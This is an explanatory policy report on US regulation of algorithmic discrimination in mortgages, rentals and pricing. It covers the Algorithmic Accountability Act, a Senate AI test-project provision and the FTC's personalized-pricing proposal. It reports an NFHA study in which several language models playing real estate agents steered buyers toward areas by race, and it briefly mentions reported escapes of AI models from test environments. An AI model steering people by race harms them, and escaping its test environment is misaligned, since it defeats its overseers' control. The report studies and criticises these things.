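### One mortgage model under the three regimes

Suppose a non-bank mortgage company with $80 million in annual receipts builds a model that relies heavily on the length of an applicant's credit history. The model approves 80 percent of white applicants and 62 percent of Black applicants. The company could also build a second version that adds rent payments and bank-account cash flow. In *AI Innovation Explored*, Rice (2024) told a House committee that these can be better measures of risk for underserved groups. Assume the second version predicts default as well as the first and approves the same share of white applicants, but 72 percent of Black applicants.

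Under existing law, a rejected Black applicant could bring a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. The second version would be strong evidence for her, but she probably wouldn't know it existed. The credit act entitles her to the main reasons for the refusal, so the lender might cite her short credit history without mentioning the gap in approval rates. In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew its guidance on how to give these reasons when lenders use complex algorithms, but the duty to give them remains. Neither act expressly requires lenders to search regularly for fairer models. Much of the pressure to do so came from regulators, who have largely stopped applying it.

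The Algorithmic Accountability Act would require the lender to check for the gap. Federal disclosure law already requires mortgage lenders to ask applicants their race, although applicants can decline to answer, so the company could compare approval rates by race. It would report the 18-point difference to the FTC and try to reduce it. If it kept the first version, it would have to explain in writing why the second was unsuitable. The applicant could not sue over a poor assessment, but her lawyers might obtain the assessment in a Fair Housing Act case because the bill does not expressly protect assessments from disclosure in court. The bill would not apply if the lender were a bank.

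Under the AI Civil Rights Act, a gap this large would almost certainly trigger an independent audit before launch. Because the second version works equally well, using the first would be unlawful, and the applicant could sue under the act. The disparate-impact test would be in the statute, so the CFPB could not remove it by regulation as it did for the credit act.

The assumption of equal accuracy matters because, if the second version missed more defaults, the lender could argue that it did not serve the same interest. The dispute would then be about how much accuracy the law expects a lender to give up.

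### Industry's objections

Cost is a common complaint about these bills. In *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026), ITIF, a technology policy think tank, prefers the SECURE Data Act to the 2022 and 2024 privacy bills partly because it would reduce compliance costs. The Algorithmic Accountability Act exempts most small companies that only use algorithmic systems, and it directs the FTC to consider the administrative burden. But its threshold for suppliers is low, and a company with $5 million in receipts could struggle with a dozen categories of testing and paperwork.

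A second objection is that the bill singles out software when people also discriminate. Some evidence supports this. Rice (2023), in *Written Statement of Ms. Lisa Rice*, told a Senate forum that discriminatory automated pricing costs Black and Latino mortgage borrowers $765 million a year. The study she cited, by Robert Bartlett and colleagues, attributed that sum to mortgage lenders generally, and found that online lenders' algorithms discriminated about 40 percent less than face-to-face lenders. The bill partly answers the objection by requiring companies to study the process that a new system replaces. A good assessment could therefore show that a biased model is still an improvement, but it would also show where the model could be better.

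Landlords emphasise the laws they already have to follow. The National Multifamily Housing Council (NMHC) told a House committee that its industry wants to use AI while complying with existing rules such as the Fair Housing Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act. These laws do overlap with the two algorithm bills, especially for mortgage lenders. But they are mostly enforced after someone has been harmed and has found out why, whereas both bills require testing in advance. The landlords' argument has also weakened since federal agencies stopped pursuing disparate impact, because fewer officials now check whether companies comply.

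### What NFHA asked for

NFHA's requests became more specific over time. In the October 2023 statement, Rice asked for a comprehensive AI law based on the White House's Blueprint, better training for federal staff, and a review of how agencies oversee AI bias. Three months later, Rice told senators that people should own their personal data and that companies should need consent to reuse it. A press release from the National Fair Housing Alliance (2024) repeated the point. When senators published an AI roadmap that May, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Congress Must Take Broader, Swift Action to Protect People and Communities* (2024) praised it as a first step.

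By July 2024, Rice wanted companies to audit their systems regularly, search for less discriminatory alternatives and replace systems that discriminate. She also said that people who opt out of automated screening should not lose their chance at a home. Her proposals were more demanding than the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which imposes no general duty to replace a discriminatory system. She did not name any pending bill in her recommendations to both chambers of Congress.

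In October 2025, NFHA and 33 other organisations wrote to the White House science office, which had asked which regulations were holding AI back. NFHA signed first and the Leadership Conference second. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that civil rights law makes responsible AI possible. The groups cited the Trump administration's own memo on federal agencies' use of AI, and asked it to build on those protections in four ways:

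1. Independent auditors should test high-stakes systems for bias before and after deployment.
2. Companies should publish overall audit findings and performance figures for each protected group.
3. People should be able to understand how a system reached a decision.
4. Federal money and contracts should depend on human oversight and a way to put mistakes right.

The first two go beyond the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which lists an outside audit as only one way of consulting people and does not require results by group to be made public. The AI Civil Rights Act is closer on audits. Three of the letter's signatories, EPIC, Color of Change and the Consumer Federation of America, had endorsed the Algorithmic Accountability Act a month earlier, but the letter mentions neither bill. NFHA was therefore working with supporters of the Algorithmic Accountability Act on the same subject, but this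 does not amount to endorsing the bill.

The administration largely took the opposite approach. In February 2026 the agency that oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy and guarantee mortgages, repealed its fair-lending rule. In April HUD withdrew its guidance on digital housing advertisements. In July Representative Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, asked for advice on AI. The National Fair Housing Alliance's August reply, *Request for Information on AI Risks and Modernization in Financial Services* (2026), asks Congress, among other things, to press agencies to restore their fair-lending tools.

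NFHA also proposed extending the credit act's duty to give reasons to other automated decisions in housing and finance. A tenant refused by a screening company would get a specific, accurate explanation. Companies could also publish a list of the variables their models consider, or keep one for inspectors. This would cost little and would expose obvious problems, such as the use of arrest records. It would be less useful for a model with hundreds of inputs, where discrimination can come from combinations of variables that each look harmless.

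Waters had asked whether companies should have safe harbours, which protect them from liability if they meet set conditions. NFHA replied that nothing justified exempting outside vendors from fair housing and lending law. It asked for stable funding for private fair housing groups, which include its own members, and cited their recent settlement with Tenant Turner, a rental software company they had accused of restricting access for people with housing vouchers.

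### Preemption of state AI laws

NFHA opposes letting federal law preempt (override) state law where that would stop states from policing discrimination by AI. In its reply to Waters, it argued that no single regulator should have exclusive authority over AI in housing and finance, because that regulator might be captured by industry or fail to act. The Algorithmic Accountability Act is consistent with this position because it leaves state and local law intact.

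NFHA's main evidence is the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crash, federal banking agencies used preemption to block states' fair-lending and consumer-protection work. The Supreme Court restored some state enforcement power in 2009, and Congress limited preemption in 2010. The crisis is a useful warning, but it is weaker evidence than NFHA suggests, because many subprime lenders were not federally regulated banks, and states that had the power to control them often failed to.

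The current dispute began with President Trump's executive order of December 2025 on a national AI framework. In July 2026 the FTC responded by proposing a policy statement under which federal law on deception could override state rules against AI bias. The FTC's theory is that such rules can force a company to make its system less accurate and so mislead consumers. NFHA objected that the FTC had relied on flawed data, that consumers expect protection from bias, and that state fair housing laws had coexisted with the FTC's powers for decades. The theory also does not apply when a lender can reduce a racial gap by switching to an equally accurate model, as in the mortgage example. The FTC's concern makes more sense where a state rule would require a less accurate model.

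Businesses also want relief from differing state rules. The National Association of Realtors' *Technologies / Data Privacy and Security* argues that a patchwork of privacy laws creates uncertainty and calls for one national standard. The SECURE Data Act would largely provide one. According to the law firm Wiley's *SECURE Act US House Introduces New National Privacy Framework*, the bill would override state privacy laws whose provisions "relate to" its own and leave enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general. Courts have read "relate to" broadly in other statutes, so state privacy laws that let people opt out of automated profiling in housing or lending could be at risk. Individuals would have no right to sue under the federal law.

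## Two joint campaigns of September 2026: AI test projects and surveillance pricing

On 14 September 2026, NFHA, the Leadership Conference and seven other organisations wrote to Senate leaders to oppose a bill that would let financial firms ask to be excused from federal rules for AI test projects. On 25 September, NFHA and the Leadership Conference led 27 organisations in asking the FTC to ban surveillance pricing, which means setting a price for an individual based on their personal data.

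### How AI test projects would work

The exemptions are in section 10509 of the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act*, a long bill that mostly concerns cryptocurrency. Under the July 2026 draft, six financial regulators, including the CFPB and the Federal Reserve, would each run an "AI Innovation Lab". A firm they regulate could apply for an AI test project, a trial of an AI product during which a regulator waives or modifies some rules. The process would have four steps:

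1. The firm names the regulation it wants waived or changed and proposes another way to comply. It explains why this is essential to its operation and how it would manage the risks.
2. The firm describes the benefits. It can choose between serving the public interest, improving access to a product and protecting consumers, and it must also show a gain in something like efficiency, innovation or risk management. It must rule out risks to national security and the financial system.
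3. The regulator has 120 days to decide and can take another 120. It must approve the application if the firm shows that it more likely than not meets the conditions. If the regulator still has not decided after the extension, the project goes ahead automatically.
4. During the project, the regulator can enforce the regulation only in the way the approved plan sets out. Other financial regulators generally cannot enforce it at all.

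Regulators would keep their powers over fraud, market manipulation and unsafe banking practices. They could also ask a court to stop a project that put consumers in immediate danger. But a firm would not have to show that its product treats racial or other groups fairly, and discrimination is not among the listed grounds for stopping a project. Projects would run for at least a year, with no maximum.

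The section's stated aim is to let firms experiment "without unnecessary or unduly burdensome regulation or expectation of enforcement actions". Judging by the conditions for approval, its sponsors expect benefits such as wider access to financial products and stronger competition. Their case is reasonable, because regulators wrote many lending rules with human underwriters in mind, and a lender may drop a useful model rather than risk a penalty. But lenders don't need a waiver to try the rent and bank-account data that NFHA favours, so the argument for test projects is strong only where a particular rule blocks a useful product.

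The same bill contains a much tighter scheme for securities and commodities firms. It admits only firms with no more than 25 employees and $10 million in annual revenue, and limits them to $20 million of customers' money. Trials last two years, or three with an extension. Firms must publish their applications, except for confidential details, and can seek relief only from securities and commodities regulation. Section 10509 has none of these limits, although a regulator could restrict the size of a particular project.

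### The nine organisations' objections

Common Cause and others (2026) wrote that they "cannot support section 10509" and reserved their views on the rest of the bill. The nine names are listed alphabetically, so their order does not show who led the work.

The groups argued that firms would escape fair lending and consumer protection law and in effect write their own rules. This is partly right. The section lets regulators waive regulations, not statutes, so the Fair Housing Act and the credit act would still apply. Nothing in the section stops a rejected borrower or the Justice Department from suing. HUD is not one of the six regulators, so its fair housing rules probably can't be waived. But the CFPB could waive parts of the credit act's Regulation B. The act also protects lenders that rely in good faith on an official CFPB approval, so a lender might use its test project as a defence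 if a borrower sues.

The groups also feared that agency heads would favour certain firms, giving them an advantage over competitors that followed the ordinary rules. The conditions are vague enough to allow this. But regulators would have too little discretion to reject applications, because they would have to approve any that met the conditions. If an agency missed the extended deadline, the application would count as approved, so an understaffed agency could let a harmful project through without anyone deciding it was acceptable.

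Their objection to secrecy is harder to answer. Regulators would report the projects' results to Congress every year but could not name the firms. If regulators stop enforcing a rule, borrowers and fair housing groups matter more as a check, but they could not learn from these reports which lenders to examine. The groups also cited recent escapes of AI models from test environments as a reason for tighter testing rules, but those were failures of computer security and have little bearing on a biased lending model.

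The groups described four things that they said would be legal under the section:

- A firm could ignore a borrower who says that an appraisal was racially biased.
- A mortgage lender could stop collecting data on applicants' race and ethnicity.
- A lender could avoid enforcement even if evidence showed that it had unlawfully refused creditworthy Black applicants.
- A firm could offer only expensive, inferior products in Black and Latino areas while offering better ones in white areas.

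The mortgage data example is plausible under the July text. Mortgage lenders collect these data under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, and a CFPB regulation sets the detailed rules. A non-bank lender could therefore ask the CFPB for permission to omit the data, perhaps because it wants an AI underwriting product that never handles demographic information. It could meet the conditions on benefits by showing that the product makes faster decisions and reaches more borrowers.

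The difficult part would be explaining why leaving out the data is "essential to the operation of the entity". A careful regulator should refuse, since a lender can record race for reporting without giving it to the model. But a sympathetic regulator might accept the explanation, and a slow one might miss the deadline. The statute also calls for data by race, and the section does not waive statutes. However, borrowers generally cannot sue under the disclosure act, so enforcement would depend largely on the agency that had just granted the waiver. Without the data, outsiders would find it very hard to detect a gap in approval rates like the 18-point one in the earlier mortgage example.

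### NFHA's study of racial steering

The groups cited research from NFHA's Responsible AI Lab as evidence that AI already discriminates in housing. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for racial steering. The Fair Housing Act prohibits steering, which means directing homebuyers to different areas because of their race.

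The researchers tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Grok 2. They told each model to act as a real estate agent in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York and to recommend five ZIP codes to a buyer from out of state. The prompt described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or white, or did not mention race.

The team used three kinds of prompt. The baseline described the buyer only by race. The second added one of four sets of preferences, such as a family's wish for good schools, parks and a sense of safety. The third also asked the model to infer the buyer's priorities before choosing. The team ran every combination 20 times, which produced 2,880 responses per model and 20,160 in total.

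They then calculated how often each model recommended each ZIP code, and compared this with the share of residents who belonged to the buyer's own group. The result is a rank correlation between −1 and 1. A positive figure means that the model favoured areas where more people of the buyer's race live, and a negative figure means that it favoured areas where fewer do. These are the statistically significant results at baseline:

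| City | Black buyers | Hispanic buyers | White buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Grok 0.52 | GPT-4o 0.53 | GPT-4o 0.74, Grok 0.68 |
| Houston | Claude 0.55 | Llama −0.48 | GPT-4o 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | Mistral 0.90, GPT-4o 0.60, Claude 0.57 | GPT-4o 0.58, Claude 0.56 | GPT-4o 0.69, Claude 0.61 |
| New York | Llama 0.37 | Mistral 0.62, Grok 0.40 | Llama 0.74 |

Of the 84 combinations of seven models, four cities and three groups, 18 gave significant results, 17 of them positive. Chance alone would produce about two significant positive results, so the pattern is real, but most combinations showed no clear sign of it. Some of the figures are also shaky. Mistral's 0.90 in Los Angeles, judging by its p-value, rests on only about eight ZIP codes. The results for white buyers are ambiguous because a model may recommend mostly white areas to everyone by default.

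Adding preferences generally led more models to steer, but the direction varied. For Black buyers, the significant correlations were between 0.38 and 0.58 in Chicago, Los Angeles and New York, but negative in Houston. Models also steered Hispanic buyers in Houston and New York away from Hispanic areas. Asking the model to infer the buyer's priorities often weakened steering for Black buyers but had uneven effects for the other groups. Samad and colleagues conclude that developers cannot assume a model's test results in one city will hold in another.

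The clearest evidence of harm came from Chicago. When families asked for good schools and parks, GPT-4o and Claude recommended majority-Black ZIP codes on the South Side to Black families. Many of these ZIP codes scored poorly on an index of income, poverty, employment and similar measures. The models mostly recommended the more prosperous North Side to families of other races or of no stated race. The nine organisations told senators that leading models steer Black buyers to areas of lower economic opportunity. That claim is broader than the Chicago result supports, but earlier work makes it more credible. *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (Liu, So and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 with 168,000 prompts and also found that it steered minority homeseekers towards areas with less opportunity.

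The companies have since released much newer models, which may behave differently. The NFHA team also stated the buyer's race, whereas a chatbot is more likely to infer it from a name or past conversations. The study is good evidence that language models can treat race as relevant to what a customer wants. But because it looked at house hunting rather than lending, it is only indirect evidence about the financial products that section 10509 would cover.

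### The bill since September

The Senate Banking Committee had approved the crypto bill 15 to 9 in May, according to Markets Media. On 15 September, the day after the letter, the full Senate voted 49 to 50 on whether to take it up, 11 short of the 60 votes needed. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted no, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

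The letter probably had little to do with this. PYMNTS's *Senate Clarity Act Vote Tees Up Crypto Collision With Traditional Finance* (2026) described a fight centred on crypto companies' involvement with banks. The vote was also procedural, as EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026) explains, so senators never voted on section 10509 itself. In mid-November, Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026) still treated passage before January as an open question. If the bill does not pass by then, it will lapse along with the test projects, though sponsors could revive them in the next Congress.

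### The FTC's proposal on personalized pricing

The FTC calls surveillance pricing "personalized pricing". On 19 August 2026, its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on how the agency should police it. The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) concerns businesses that use personal data to estimate, for example, how much a customer would pay or how likely they are to compare prices elsewhere.

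The FTC's argument is mainly about deception. The agency acknowledges that personalized pricing has long been normal in some markets, but says that in many others shoppers reasonably expect to see the same price as everyone else. A business that secretly personalizes prices in those markets may mislead shoppers, and federal law prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026), a law-firm summary, says that to avoid misleading shoppers, a business should disclose that the price is personalized, the basis for personalizing it and the types of data used. PPC Land's *Retailers face FTC enforcement over undisclosed personalized pricing*, a trade-press report, notes that the document is not a rule and bans nothing, but describes the conduct the agency intends to pursue.

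The FTC also says that Congress has not authorized it to prohibit personalized pricing in all circumstances. InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026) calls this concession unusual for an agency. To treat a practice as unfair, the FTC must show that it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A personalized discount would often not meet these criteria for unfairness, which makes a complete ban difficult.

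That still leaves room to prohibit some kinds of personalized pricing. According to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026), the FTC considers it a substantial injury when someone pays more because of undisclosed data use. But in a footnote, the FTC declined to say whether some practices remain unfair even after full disclosure. Advocates who want more than disclosure would need the agency to find that some do.

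### The call for a ban

On 25 September, the extended deadline for comments, NFHA and the Leadership Conference filed theirs on behalf of 27 organisations, urging the FTC to ban surveillance pricing outright (Smith, 2026, *National Fair Housing Alliance and The Leadership Conference Lead Coalition*). This was a strict position for NFHA, whose AI policy principles, published in July, had not called for abandoning any type of tool.

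Other advocates asked for less, and Consumer Reports called the FTC's move encouraging. In February, EPIC (2026) had joined consumer groups in asking for a rule requiring companies to disclose surveillance pricing. EPIC and other groups have also urged the FTC to treat it as an unfair practice. The Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026) recommends going beyond disclosure by limiting harmful uses of data and giving consumers more control.

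Disclosure may not be enough to prevent discrimination in rents. Suppose a landlord's website quotes $2,000 a month to visitors whose browsing suggests that they are comparing several buildings, and $2,100 to everyone else. If 30 percent of white visitors and 60 percent of Black visitors see the higher price, the average quote is $2,030 for white visitors and $2,060 for Black visitors. The landlord could satisfy the FTC by stating clearly that it uses browsing history to estimate who is comparing buildings, whereas a ban on such pricing would give everyone the same quote. With only the disclosure, a renter would know that her data affected the price, but not what other people pay or that Black visitors are quoted more on average.

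The renter might have a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act if she could obtain the figures. The FTC would not bring a discrimination case for her, because it has given up such claims under its authority over unfair practices. To persuade the current FTC, civil rights groups would need to emphasise the money that consumers of all races lose. A general ban would matter most for groceries and other retail goods, where federal law gives shoppers little protection against prices with a disparate impact.

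An outright ban is harder to define in lending because mortgage lenders already use personal data, such as credit scores, to set individual rates. NFHA's work on credit models has aimed to make those decisions fairer, not to give every borrower the same rate. A workable ban would have to distinguish between estimating the risk of lending to someone and estimating how much they are willing to pay. That distinction could be difficult to enforce if a single model does both.

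### Objections from business

Lawyers who advise companies have questioned the FTC's reasoning. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Second Sweep* (2026) points out that the agency cited nothing for its claim that shoppers expect the shelf price to be the same for everyone. The deception theory depends on what consumers believe, so if most people who use a shop's app already expect personal offers, the shop is less likely to be misleading them. The objection weakens the case for a ban less, since a practice can be unfair even when everyone knows about it.

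Personalized pricing can also help customers. A shop might offer a lower price to someone who could not otherwise afford a product, and a broad ban could end loyalty discounts along with hidden surcharges. The FTC responds that consumers are less likely to benefit as the techniques become more sophisticated. This is plausible, because a company that knows exactly what each person will pay has little reason to charge less. But the balance of benefit and harm will vary between markets, which favours banning the practice for essentials such as rent and food over banning it everywhere.

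Some states already regulate surveillance pricing. New York requires disclosure, Maryland restricts personalized pricing of groceries, and New Jersey has two new laws on data-driven pricing, one for rental and other residential housing and one for retail. DLA Piper warns that states define the practice differently, so national retailers could face overlapping or conflicting duties. A uniform federal ban might reduce that problem, but the FTC cannot create one by adopting its proposed statement. The FTC would need to write a binding rule within its existing powers, or Congress would need to pass a law.
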